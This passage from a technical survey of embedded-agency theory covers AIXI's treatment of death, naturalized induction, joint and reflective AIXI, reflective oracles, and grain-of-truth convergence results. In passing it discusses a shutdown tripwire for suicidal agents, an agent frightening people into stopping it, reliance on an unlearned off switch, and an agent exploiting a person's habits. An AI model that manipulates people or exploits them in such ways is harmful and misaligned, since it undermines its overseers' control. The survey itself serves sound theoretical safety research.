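Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximizes reward, this kind of death is equivalent to receiving the same zero-reward percept forever. Adding such a percept to any environment $\nu$, so that it appears with probability $L_\nu$ at each step and repeats forever once it has appeared, leaves the value of every policy unchanged. AIXI therefore already has an equivalent of the special death symbol that Bensinger discussed.

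Death's value of zero also explains why it looks bad to an agent with positive rewards and good to one with negative rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward ordinarily leaves an agent's preferences unchanged. Rewards of 0.2 and 0.9 become −0.8 and −0.1, and the second is still better. But the value of death stays at zero, so death goes from the worst outcome to the best. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment never takes an action certain to kill it if its rewards are non-negative and some other action has positive value. They also prove that if its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one exists.

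They suggest that designers might use this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself as soon as it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further, and designers would not have to specify in advance what level of ability is too dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a risk and that giving it a safe way to end itself is a hard design problem. For example, the agent's quickest way to stop might be to frighten people into stopping it.

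The results about learning bear more directly on the anvil. Let $\mu$ be an environment in which the agent may die, and let $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ be the same environment with its probabilities scaled up so that the agent always survives. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of $\mu$ against $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ by $1 - L_\mu$, where $L_\mu$ is the risk of death at that step under $\mu$. If every step carries a 10 per cent risk, 50 steps multiply the odds by $0.9^{50}$, or about 1/194. Surviving more danger therefore makes the agent more confident that there was none. Only its own death could correct this belief, and it learns nothing after that. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along the history it experiences, whatever the real risk.

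This does not mean that AIXI will jump off a cliff. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with two actions, one safe and the other certainly fatal. An AIXI that always takes the safe action gets no evidence about the fatal one, so it keeps its initial probability that the fatal action would kill it. AIXI can therefore become sure that it will live forever without concluding that no action could kill it.

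Bensinger was therefore wrong if he meant that AIXI cannot represent the end of its experience. But a narrower version of his complaint holds, because whether the robot drops the anvil depends on the prior weight of the programs in which the drop is fatal, and its experience before the drop might never correct that weight. The result also reveals a risk in Xia's training scheme: although injuries that reduce the robot's reward may teach it caution, narrowly escaping death unharmed makes it less cautious.

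Bensinger also pointed out in the discussion of his post that a program which halts predicts the end of everything, not a world that continues without AIXI. An agent with goals outside itself would need to be able to predict a world without it, because it would have to consider what happens to those goals after it is gone.

### Soares's three blanks

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, tried to state naturalized induction as precisely as Ray Solomonoff had stated ordinary induction in 1964. In Solomonoff's problem, an environment is a machine $M$ that prints one bit after another. Before bit $M_t$ appears, the predictor $A$ names a probability $A_t$ that it will be a 1. Soares writes the predictor's score on one machine, and its overall score, as

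$$S_M(A) = \sum_{t} \left[M_t \log A_t + (1 - M_t)\log(1 - A_t)\right], \qquad SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, S_M(A),$$

where $\langle M \rangle$ is the number of bits needed to specify the machine. At each step the predictor scores the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the bit that appeared, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and a confident mistake scores far below it. These two lines define what it is to predict well, and a researcher can compare any algorithm with that standard, including algorithms that nobody could run.

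A naturalized version would need a counterpart to each ingredient, and Soares leaves all of them open:

1. *The set of environments.* Most machines do not contain the algorithm that is under test, so it makes little sense to test the algorithm on all of them. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a machine to contain an algorithm. The set must also include the real world, even if present-day physics is wrong about it.
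2. *The score on one environment.* Solomonoff's predictor can only watch. An agent inside the world could build a better sensor, or simplify its surroundings to make them easier to predict, and it is unclear whether either should count as success.
3. *The weights.* They should favour simple worlds, but a measure of simplicity for "possible realities" is harder to define than one for programs.

Solomonoff's own solution does not work for an agent inside the world, because it requires the predictor to be larger than every environment. Limiting the predictor's size does not help much. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only machines up to a certain length that run for at most $t$ steps between one observation and the next. To simulate them all, the predictor must run for more than $t$ steps, and so must any world that contains it. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to every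 world in which it exists. An agent inside the world would have to reason about computations that it cannot carry out, and Soares noted that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed.

Acting in the world adds a further difficulty, which Soares illustrates with the Heating Up game. A box holds ten prizes, and the agent's reward is the number it gets. The agent can take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking it requires a very long computation. A thermometer in the box destroys every prize if the agent's computer gets too hot. The standard model cannot represent this game, because the reward depends on how much computing the agent does as well as on its action.

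A reader of *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015), Soares's online announcement of the report, asked why the agent could not learn about its hardware through its observations. The computer in the game could have sensors for its own heat. These would help the agent predict when the prizes are about to burn, and it might learn that attempting the greedy action usually ends badly. But it still could not decide to think less, because the standard model does not let an agent choose how much it computes.

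Soares also asks what it means to say that an agent "could have" acted differently. If the agent and its world are both deterministic, the agent's program determines its action, so it could only act differently in a world where a different program was running. This question doesn't arise in the standard model, which treats the action as an input that can be set freely. Goals raise a related problem. Designers who want an agent to produce diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, need a way to find the carbon atoms in whatever model of physics the agent adopts. Soares also leaves open the problem of finding this bridge rule for goals.

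*Naturalized Induction*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, lists "formalizing or generalizing the anvil problem" as a subproblem. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, which derives its bridge using a construction called the bridge transform. The AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses how the theory helps with naturalized induction.

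### An agent that is only bits on a tape

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), which predates Bensinger and Soares's work, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed removing the line between agent and environment entirely. In their most extreme model, the universe is a computation on a tape and the agent is a collection of bits on that tape. The computation reads and overwrites the agent's bits by the same rules as any other bits. The agent has no input channel, no output channel and no protected policy.

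In this model, the universe can damage the agent, copy it, read its code or turn it into something else, so the model can express all five safety questions. But it provides very few tools for answering them. The convergence and optimality theorems about AIXI concern a policy that stays fixed while percepts come in, and this model has neither a policy nor percepts. A proof about "the agent" at a later time would first have to establish which bits, if any, are still the agent.

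According to Soares, Orseau and Ring characterize the problem facing the human designers, who must choose what to write on the tape. The formula requires the designers to supply a probability distribution that already captures their beliefs about the environment. Soares concludes that the formula sheds little light on naturalized induction, where the problem was how to arrive at such beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

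### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter made a much smaller change to AIXI. They let the agent's hypotheses predict its actions as well as its percepts, so that the same laws account for both. This is the most obvious repair, but they noticed that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

Write the history as one long string, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, in which actions and percepts alternate. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ is now a probability distribution over whole strings of this kind, and the class contains every such distribution that a program can approximate from below, with totals of less than one again allowed. The universal distribution is their weighted sum,

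$$\xi_U(a_1e_1 \dots a_te_t) = \sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(a_1e_1 \dots a_te_t).$$

To plan, the agent needs the probability of a percept given the history $h$ and a possible action $a_t$. Ordinary conditioning gives

$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h, a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h,a_t)\, \nu_i(e_t \mid h, a_t), \qquad w_i(h, a_t) = \frac{w_i\, \nu_i(h,a_t)}{\xi_U(h,a_t)}.$$

(The paper's printed formula for the new weights omits the factor $w_i$, although the line before it implies the factor.) The weight of a hypothesis now depends on the action the agent is considering. If $w_i(h)$ is the weight before the action, then

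$$w_i(h,a_t) = w_i(h)\,\frac{\nu_i(a_t \mid h)}{\xi_U(a_t \mid h)},$$

so the agent updates on an action exactly as it does on a percept. Joint AIXI is the agent that maximizes expected reward under these predictions. Wyeth and Hutter classify the result as a form of evidential decision theory.

The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect. The agent starts with two equally weighted hypotheses. Under the first, the agent and its copy each cooperate with probability 0.9, and under the second, each cooperates with probability 0.1. AIXI keeps the weights equal whichever action it considers. It expects the copy to cooperate half the time, so it values cooperation at 1 and defection at 2, and defects. When joint AIXI considers cooperating, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9. The copy then cooperates with probability 0.82, and cooperation is worth 1.64. When joint AIXI considers defecting,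 the weight of the second hypothesis rises to 0.9. The copy then cooperates with probability 0.18, and defection is worth 1.36, so joint AIXI cooperates.

The reweighting depends on hypotheses that link the agent's actions to the rest of the world. If every hypothesis consisted of a policy and an environment with independent priors, an action would be evidence only about the policy, the policy's part of the formula would cancel, and the predictions would be those of ordinary AIXI. The universal distribution also includes hypotheses in which one law produces both the magnet on the chip and the strange action that follows.

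Joint AIXI can therefore learn from damage to its chip, which AIXI cannot do. Its planning is less of an improvement, because it computes the value of an action by assuming that it will also select the best action at every later step. So even if its leading hypothesis is that its actions will be random after the anvil falls, it ignores that prediction when deciding whether to drop the anvil. Wyeth and Hutter call the decision rule "somewhat short-sighted", because the agent's forecast of the next percept ignores the actions it intends to take afterwards.

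### When the percept copies the action

The two main theorems about joint AIXI concern its ability to learn. Consider a very simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the number it chose as its reward. Ordinary AIXI's mixture contains this environment with some prior weight $w$. The environment assigns probability one to each percept that occurs, so the mixture's probability for the whole sequence of percepts never falls below $w$, and the agent soon predicts almost perfectly.

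Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictions can fail here. For some sequence of actions, the product of the probabilities that joint AIXI assigns to the percepts at each step tends to zero. The proof uses a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about strings in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. For some such strings, the universal distribution never converges to predicting the repeated bits. Infinitely often, it assigns the correct bit a probability below some fixed number less than one, so the product of these probabilities tends to zero.

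The hypothesis class contains a hypothesis that predicts every percept correctly, by treating each action as a fair coin toss and the percept as a copy of the action. But a hypothesis about the joint string must also assign probabilities to the actions. This one gives each action probability 1/2, so its weight halves at every step relative to a hypothesis that predicts the actions correctly. An opponent who chooses the actions can exploit this, but only with an uncomputable sequence, because the universal distribution eventually learns any computable string.

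The positive theorem concerns a modified agent. Its designers divide the probability of each possible next symbol by their sum, so that the probabilities always add up to one:

$$\hat\xi_U(e_t \mid h,a_t) = \frac{\xi_U(e_t \mid h,a_t)}{\sum_{e} \xi_U(e \mid h,a_t)}.$$

With this normalization, if the environment is deterministic and computable and never stops producing percepts, the probability the agent assigns to the next percept tends to one for every sequence of actions. This includes the copying environment and the sequences on which the original version fails. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

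Together the two theorems show why the original version fails. On the opponent's sequence, the normalized probability of the correct percept tends to one, so the original agent cannot be putting much probability on the wrong percept. The probability it doesn't assign to the correct percept must therefore be assigned to neither. In Martin and colleagues' terms, joint AIXI presses 1, sees 1, presses 0, sees 0, and repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to its own imminent death. Normalization fixes this by ruling out death in advance. This lets the agent learn deterministic environments, but it also removes the only feature of AIXI's mathematics that could represent the anvil as fatal.

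Wyeth and Hutter also mention, in an aside, the option of converting each joint hypothesis into an ordinary environment before mixing, so that only percepts change the weights. This mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a constant fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, so it learns the copying environment. Under some hypotheses in the mixture, an action may still be evidence about the world, but those hypotheses gain weight only by predicting percepts well. Wyeth and Hutter prove nothing about how an agent with this mixture would act.

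Neither theorem establishes how joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary chooses them because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than anything in its own hypothesis class, and they found no useful guarantee about its actions. Its policy may never produce the sequences on which it fails. The positive theorem holds for all sequences, including the agent's own, but it covers only predictions of the percept that follows the action taken. An agent could predict all of those percepts correctly and still be wrong about what would follow the actions it never tries, and its choices depend on both kinds of prediction. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well even in reasonable environments. They prefer reflective AIXI, which belongs to its own hypothesis class, so its actions need not be treated as an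 adversary's.

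## Reflective oracles and agents that model each other

Suppose two computer programs play matching pennies. Each picks heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point if the picks match, and player 2 wins a point if they differ. Each program has the other's source code and unlimited computing power. If each tries to predict the other's pick by running its code, neither ever picks anything, because player 1's code runs player 2's code, which runs player 1's code, and so on forever.

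*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) argues that a better method of prediction would not help. The programs are deterministic, so player 1 definitely picks either heads or tails. If it picks heads and player 2 can predict this, player 2 picks tails. If player 1 can predict that, it picks tails too, contradicting the assumption that it picks heads. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program ever stops, does not help either, because it cannot in general predict programs that use the oracle.

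Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomize. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players pick heads with probability 1/2. But the theory requires the players to be listed in advance, and it treats them as a special kind of object. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that treat their opponents as an ordinary part of the environment, like rocks or clouds.

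### An oracle that may answer at random

A reflective oracle $O$ takes two inputs, a program $M$ and a threshold $p$ between 0 and 1. The program outputs 0 or 1, and it may toss coins and consult $O$ along the way. The oracle answers the question of whether $M$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$:

$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1, \qquad P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0.$$

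If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. Repeated calls are independent. An oracle is therefore an infinite table that lists, for each query, the probability that it answers 1.

The entries affect the programs' outputs, which in turn constrain the entries. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then output the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1 - q$.

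- If $q$ is less than 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, so $q$ would have to be 1.
- If $q$ is greater than 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, so $q$ would have to be 0.
- If $q$ is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss. If the program instead queries the oracle on whether its probability of outputting 1 is above 0.3, and again outputs the opposite of the answer, the same reasoning gives $q = 0.7$.

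Some programs run forever on some of their coin tosses. For example, a program might output 1 with probability 0.3, output 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stop. A stronger version of the definition requires the oracle to answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but lets it switch from 1 to 0 anywhere between them. In effect, the oracle divides the remaining 0.2 probability between the two outputs. Another program can find the switching point by repeatedly halving the interval, and so obtain output probabilities that sum to 1 without running the original program.

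### Why such an oracle exists

A single table has to satisfy these conditions for infinitely many programs at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one exists with a fixed-point theorem. They start with an arbitrary table of answers and a second table that lists, for each program, a probability of outputting 1. They then revise both tables:

1. The revised answer to the query $(M,p)$ is 1 if the second table lists a probability above $p$ for $M$, and 0 if it lists one below $p$. If the two are equal, any probability of answering 1 is allowed.
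2. The revised probability for a program comes from one step of its computation. If the program halts, its output settles the matter. If it tosses a coin, the new value is the average of the values listed for the two states it could move to. If it consults the oracle, the average uses the probability in the table of answers.

A pair of tables that counts as a revision of itself gives a reflective oracle. The infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a pair if the allowed revisions meet some conditions on continuity and shape, and the rule for ties ensures that they do. In the contrary program example, the required answer jumps from 0 to 1 as the program's probability rises past 1/2, while the program's probability falls as $q$ rises. If the oracle could answer only 0 or 1, the graphs of these two relationships would not meet because of the jump. The rule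 for ties fills the jump with a vertical line, so the graphs cross at 1/2.

This proof gives no method for finding the oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) does. Its algorithm lists all queries in order. At level $k$ it considers tables that cover only the first $k$ queries, with every probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps each and rejects any table that contradicts the results so far. It then extends a surviving table to level $k+1$ and backtracks if no extension survives. Since a reflective oracle exists, some line of extensions continues forever. Each level has finitely many tables, so the algorithm backtracks to any given level only finitely often, and every entry eventually converges.

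This makes at least one reflective oracle limit-computable, though any answer read during the search may change when the search backtracks. The number of possible tables is also enormous, already more than $10^{30}$ at level 10, where each table covers ten queries and each program runs for ten steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls the resulting theory "purely theoretical", although Leike thought the approximation result might lead to practical methods.

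Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use a reflective oracle to decide which programs halt, because the oracle's random answers remove too much information.

### Choosing an action with one query

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a program that simulates what would happen after each. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the expected utilities of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

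$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}.$$

The probability that $E$ outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle about whether this probability is above 1/2 and takes the action given by the oracle's answer. The simulated world may contain other agents of the same type. Each of them also makes just one query and then acts, so the simulation always finishes without an infinite regress.

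In matching pennies, let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 pick heads, and let action 1 be heads. Player 1 expects $y$ from heads and $1-y$ from tails, so its program $E$ outputs 1 with probability $y$. Player 2 wants the picks to differ, so its program outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $y$ were above 1/2, the oracle's answers would lead player 1 to pick heads and player 2 to pick tails, making $y$ zero, a contradiction. If $y$ were below 1/2, player 1 would pick tails and player 2 heads, making $y$ one, also a contradiction. So $y$ is 1/2, and similar reasoning shows that $x$ is 1/2 too. The programs contain no instruction to randomize, and all the randomness comes from the oracle.

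The general theorem is that agents built this way play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries reflectively. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

These agents follow causal decision theory, because the simulation replaces only the agent's own action and leaves the other agents' programs unchanged. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain of 1 from defecting becomes 1/3 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. With defection as action 1, $E$ outputs 1 with probability 2/3, so the oracle's answer always leads both twins to defect, even though each has a perfect model of the other.

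The same limitation affects the applicant for the security guard job. With a reflective oracle, the interviewer can be a program that predicts the applicant correctly, and the applicant can model the interviewer accurately. But a causal reasoner will steal once it has the job if it would gain from stealing, so the interviewer does not hire it. Reflective oracles let agents represent accurate predictors, but do not by themselves give agents a reason to be trustworthy when others predict their behavior.

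### Reflective AIXI

According to Wyeth and Hutter, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute brought AIXI inside its own hypothesis class in 2015 by giving the hypotheses access to a reflective oracle. The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, has a hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}^O_{\text{refl}}$ that contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle $O$ can produce. If a program sometimes fails to produce a percept, the oracle fills in the missing probability.

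Leike and colleagues prove in two steps that the agent belongs to its own class. The first step concerns the agent's predictions, which it makes using a weighted mixture of all the environments in the class. A program with access to $O$ can approximate this mixture from below, and the oracle turns the result into a complete set of probabilities, so the completed mixture is also in the class.

The second step is choosing an action. Because later rewards are discounted, a program with the oracle can calculate the value of each action to any desired precision. But no finite precision can establish that two actions are exactly equal in value, so a program that waited until one was clearly better might never act. The agent instead chooses with a single query of the kind described above. If one action is better, the oracle returns it, and if they tie, any answer is acceptable. The whole agent is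 then a program with access to $O$. A computable world that contains several such agents is also a program with access to $O$, so each agent gives it positive weight.

This restores realizability. Whatever policy the agent follows, the value it expects converges to the policy's true value. Wyeth and Hutter add that, with the limit-computable oracle, a program can approximate reflective AIXI in the limit. They call this a better computability result than any demonstrated for AIXI itself, whose exact choices may be harder to compute.

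Reflective AIXI can also represent more about changes to itself than AIXI can. Suppose engineers plan to replace the agent with an equally powerful one that has different goals. AIXI cannot simulate the replacement, but $\mathcal{M}^O_{\text{refl}}$ contains an environment in which the replacement controls what happens, so reflective AIXI could predict the consequences accurately. But like AIXI, it can model the change only as a loss of influence, not as a change in its goals.

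Death becomes harder to represent in one respect. In AIXI's hypotheses, missing probability stands for death, but the oracle redistributes that probability among percepts. For example, a program might simulate a robot's chip, read percepts off it, and output nothing once an anvil has crushed it. In the reflective class, this program becomes an environment in which percepts keep arriving after the anvil falls, and the definition doesn't require those percepts to carry zero reward. The class still contains environments that give zero reward forever after the anvil falls, so the agent's caution depends on the weight of these environments, as AIXI's does.

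### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player has beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plays the best reply to them. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

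This condition is hard to satisfy. Each player has beliefs about a class of strategies, and the best reply to those beliefs has to be in the same class, because the other players have to consider it too. Leike and colleagues give a small class that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A strategy in this class cooperates until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also includes the strategy that never defects first. For example, a player that expects its opponent to defect first in round 10 does best to defect first in round 9, unless it discounts the future heavily, and that strategy is also in the class. Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property, because the best reply may then lie outside the class.

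Other game theorists found reasons to doubt that any large class would work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) discusses two such results and explains how reflective oracles avoid them.

John Nachbar proved that, in games such as matching pennies, no class of strategies can meet four conditions together. The players must learn to predict each other. The class must contain simple variations of its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. Each player must always have a nearly best reply in the class. For every strategy that randomizes, the class must also contain a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomizing strategy plays with noticeable probability.

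The reflective class does not meet the last demand. It contains a strategy that, in round $t$, queries the oracle about what the $t$-th program on a list of all programs is likely to do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, so in at least one round it takes an action that the first strategy never takes then.

Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young changed each payoff by a tiny random amount. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it, and after the change they almost never are, so the players do not randomize. If they could predict each other's moves, they would exploit those predictions. They therefore fail either to learn to predict each other or to act rationally.

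Wyeth and colleagues give two replies. First, their class is countable, so it does not allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. Second, the oracle can fill in the missing probabilities of programs that never halt so that heads and tails have exactly equal value. The second reply is mathematically sound, but it depends heavily on the oracle, because the players randomize as a result of the oracle adjusting their beliefs until they are indifferent.

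### Bayesian players in a known game

The 2016 and 2024 papers contain two convergence theorems, which make different assumptions about what the players know. In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, the game repeats forever, and each player knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's actions. Players are uncertain only about how the others choose.

Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that their class of strategies satisfied Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but did not construct the class or prove the claim. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later did both. They also removed the unnecessary condition that every player know the others are Bayesian.

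Their main step is to construct a strategy $\zeta$ in the class that covers every strategy $\pi$ in it, meaning that for each $\pi$ there is a constant $c > 0$ such that $\zeta$ gives any sequence of actions at least $c$ times the probability that $\pi$ gives it. A player that predicts each opponent with $\zeta$ therefore never rules out what the opponent does. The weights in a prior like AIXI's need not add up to one, which complicates the construction. Wyeth and colleagues solve this by having the program for $\zeta$ query the oracle about the program's own completed probabilities.

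The theorem is that if all players predict in this way and play best replies, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is, with probability one, a time after which they play almost as they would in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies from which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own. In repeated matching pennies between players who care mainly about the next round, both players end up picking heads about half the time, even though nobody programmed them to explore or randomize. Against an opponent that usually played heads, player 1 would have learned to play heads.

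### Thompson sampling in an unknown game

Now suppose the players do not know the rules, or even that other players exist. Each receives only percepts and rewards and has to infer everything else. Bayesian players can fail in this setting even though they have a grain of truth.

Leike and colleagues again use matching pennies as the example. Player 1 repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always picks heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third. Either could win every round by changing its play, player 1 by always picking heads and player 2 by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each starts with a prior that gives very high probability to environments in which any departure from its current pattern means zero reward forever. Winning even a third of the rounds is better than that, so neither player ever tries anything else or gets evidence against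 its belief, and they never approach an equilibrium.

If Player 2 knew the rules, it could not hold this belief, because it could expect to win half the rounds by tossing a coin, whatever its opponent did. In an unknown environment, a Bayesian agent with an unlucky prior may therefore avoid a harmless action forever.

The second theorem replaces Bayes-optimal play with Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment over a stretch of time, and then draws again. It therefore sometimes acts on hypotheses that it considers unlikely, which provides the exploration that the Bayesian players lacked. An earlier theorem by Leike, Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Hutter, whose abstract appears on a page of the Future of Humanity Institute, shows that a single Thompson sampler becomes optimal in the long run.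 In the notation used so far, if $\mu$ is the true environment and $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \to 0,$$

where $V^*_\mu$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point on.

With a reflective oracle, each Thompson sampler's hypothesis class contains its environment, including all the other Thompson samplers, so the single-agent theorem applies to every player. Leike and colleagues conclude that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that a given player is within $\varepsilon$ of its best reply tends to one. This holds in any computable game with any number of players. With the limit-computable oracle, the strategies are also limit-computable.

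The exploration that the theorem relies on may be dangerous. Both values in the formula are calculated from the agent's current history, so the formula compares the agent with the best it could do from that point on, not from the beginning. Suppose a robot gives a weight of one per cent to the hypothesis that dropping an anvil on its own chip would yield a high reward. A Thompson sampler selects that hypothesis in about one draw in a hundred and then drops the anvil. If every later reward is zero, no policy could do better from then on, so the difference in the formula is zero and the robot still counts as optimal under the theorem.

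Leike and colleagues' single-agent paper bounds regret, but only if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. The online post *attacking the grain of truth problem using bayes savage* makes the related criticism that Thompson sampling necessarily gives up a great deal of reward before it converges. The post suggests that tamer exploration might work under some extra assumptions.

The theorem also covers only situations that arise during play. Thompson samplers generally do not learn to predict what would happen after actions that nobody takes. If nobody reaches for an agent's off switch, convergence to equilibrium implies nothing about what the agent would do if somebody did.

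### What convergence to equilibrium assures

Under both theorems, ideal agents eventually predict one another well enough that none can gain much by changing its behaviour alone, but the theorems do not guarantee that the result is good for anyone.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. With the payoffs used for the twins, two players who defect forever each earn 1 per round. If either cooperates for a round, it gets 0, so neither has a reason to change. Two players who each cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever, each earn 2 per round. If a reward next round is worth at least half as much as a reward now, neither gains by defecting first. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the convergence theorem allows either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that two Thompson samplers may therefore end in permanent defection, and that the outcome depends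 on their priors and on chance.

Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants from their actions, has a closer link to AI safety. In the cooperative version, the person and the machine share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person chooses actions partly to inform the machine, so each has to model the other. *attacking the grain of truth problem using bayes savage* argues that reasonable guarantees for such systems seem impossible under roughly realistic assumptions unless someone solves the grain of truth problem. *General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence*, a technical note from a workshop on preference specification, applies the 2016 result to this setting. Under conditions that the note calls arguably very strong, the person and the machine converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

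Agents that share a reward can still reach a bad equilibrium. Suppose a person wants tea or coffee with equal probability and can press a green or a red button before a robot makes a drink. Both get 1 if the drink is right and 0 otherwise. If the robot always makes tea, the person has no reason to use the buttons to signal a preference. If the person presses them at random, the robot has no reason to pay attention to them. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium with an average reward of 1/2, although both could get 1 every time by agreeing on what each button means. The technical note describes convergence to a Nash equilibrium as "not very strong". It leaves open how to ensure an outcome in which neither party could do better without the other doing worse, and how to give the robot a reason to learn what the person wants.

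In practice the person would not be an ideal agent either. The proof for Thompson samplers handles each player separately, so a Thompson sampler also converges to a best reply against a person with fixed, computable habits. But a best reply maximizes the agent's own reward, so if the agent and the person have different interests and the person's habits are easy to exploit, the agent will eventually exploit them as well as any policy could. If the agent's reward were poorly chosen, the theorem would then prove that the agent behaves harmfully.

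### One oracle for everyone

The convergence results also assume that all players consult the same reflective oracle. This gives the players something in common besides what they observe, as a driving game shows. Two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each picks left or right. Each gets 1 if they pick the same side and 0 if they crash. If $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities that they pick left, the first driver asks the oracle whether $y$ is above 1/2, and the second asks whether $x$ is. The conditions on the oracle have three solutions: both drivers always pick left, both always pick right, or they each toss a coin and crash half the time.

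The choice of oracle determines which of these happens. If each driver consulted a different oracle, one oracle might always answer "left" and the other "right", and the drivers would crash even though both expected to pass safely. Reflective oracles thus resolve the regress partly by assuming that the coordination problem is already solved. Repeated play lets agents learn one another's habits, but the convergence proofs still require a common oracle.

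Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for real-world players. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Two developers could in principle share an oracle by running the search algorithm with the same list of queries and the same search order. But they would have to agree on both in advance, and the algorithm would take too long to be useful.

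Neither theorem gives a rate of convergence, so even after two such agents have interacted for a year, the theorems don't guarantee that they are close to an equilibrium. The theorems also don't restrict what the agents do before they get close. The lack of a rate matters even more for a physical system, which can only approximate the oracle.

### Self-improvement

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to agents that are part of the world, but they name one serious limitation. Reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly uses its new abilities to make itself more capable.

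Real systems improve themselves mostly by thinking faster, using less memory or finding better approximations. None of these would help an agent that already computes its best action exactly. Reflective AIXI can have hypotheses about other agents that rewrite their own code, and it can consider building a machine to act on its behalf. But it never has to decide, as a bounded agent does, whether to trust a successor whose reasoning it cannot fully check. A theorem about reflective AIXI therefore cannot show that an agent would keep its goals through a series of upgrades. Wyeth and Hutter leave the question open.

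A bounded agent in that position would at least have to predict its own later behaviour, and reflective oracles do help with that. Wyeth and colleagues use one to construct a version of Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy and learns to predict it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, develops a theory of embedded equilibria for agents that may be copies of one another. One of those researchers has written that the work on reflective oracles helped inspire the theory.

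## Embedded Bayesian agents that predict themselves and their copies

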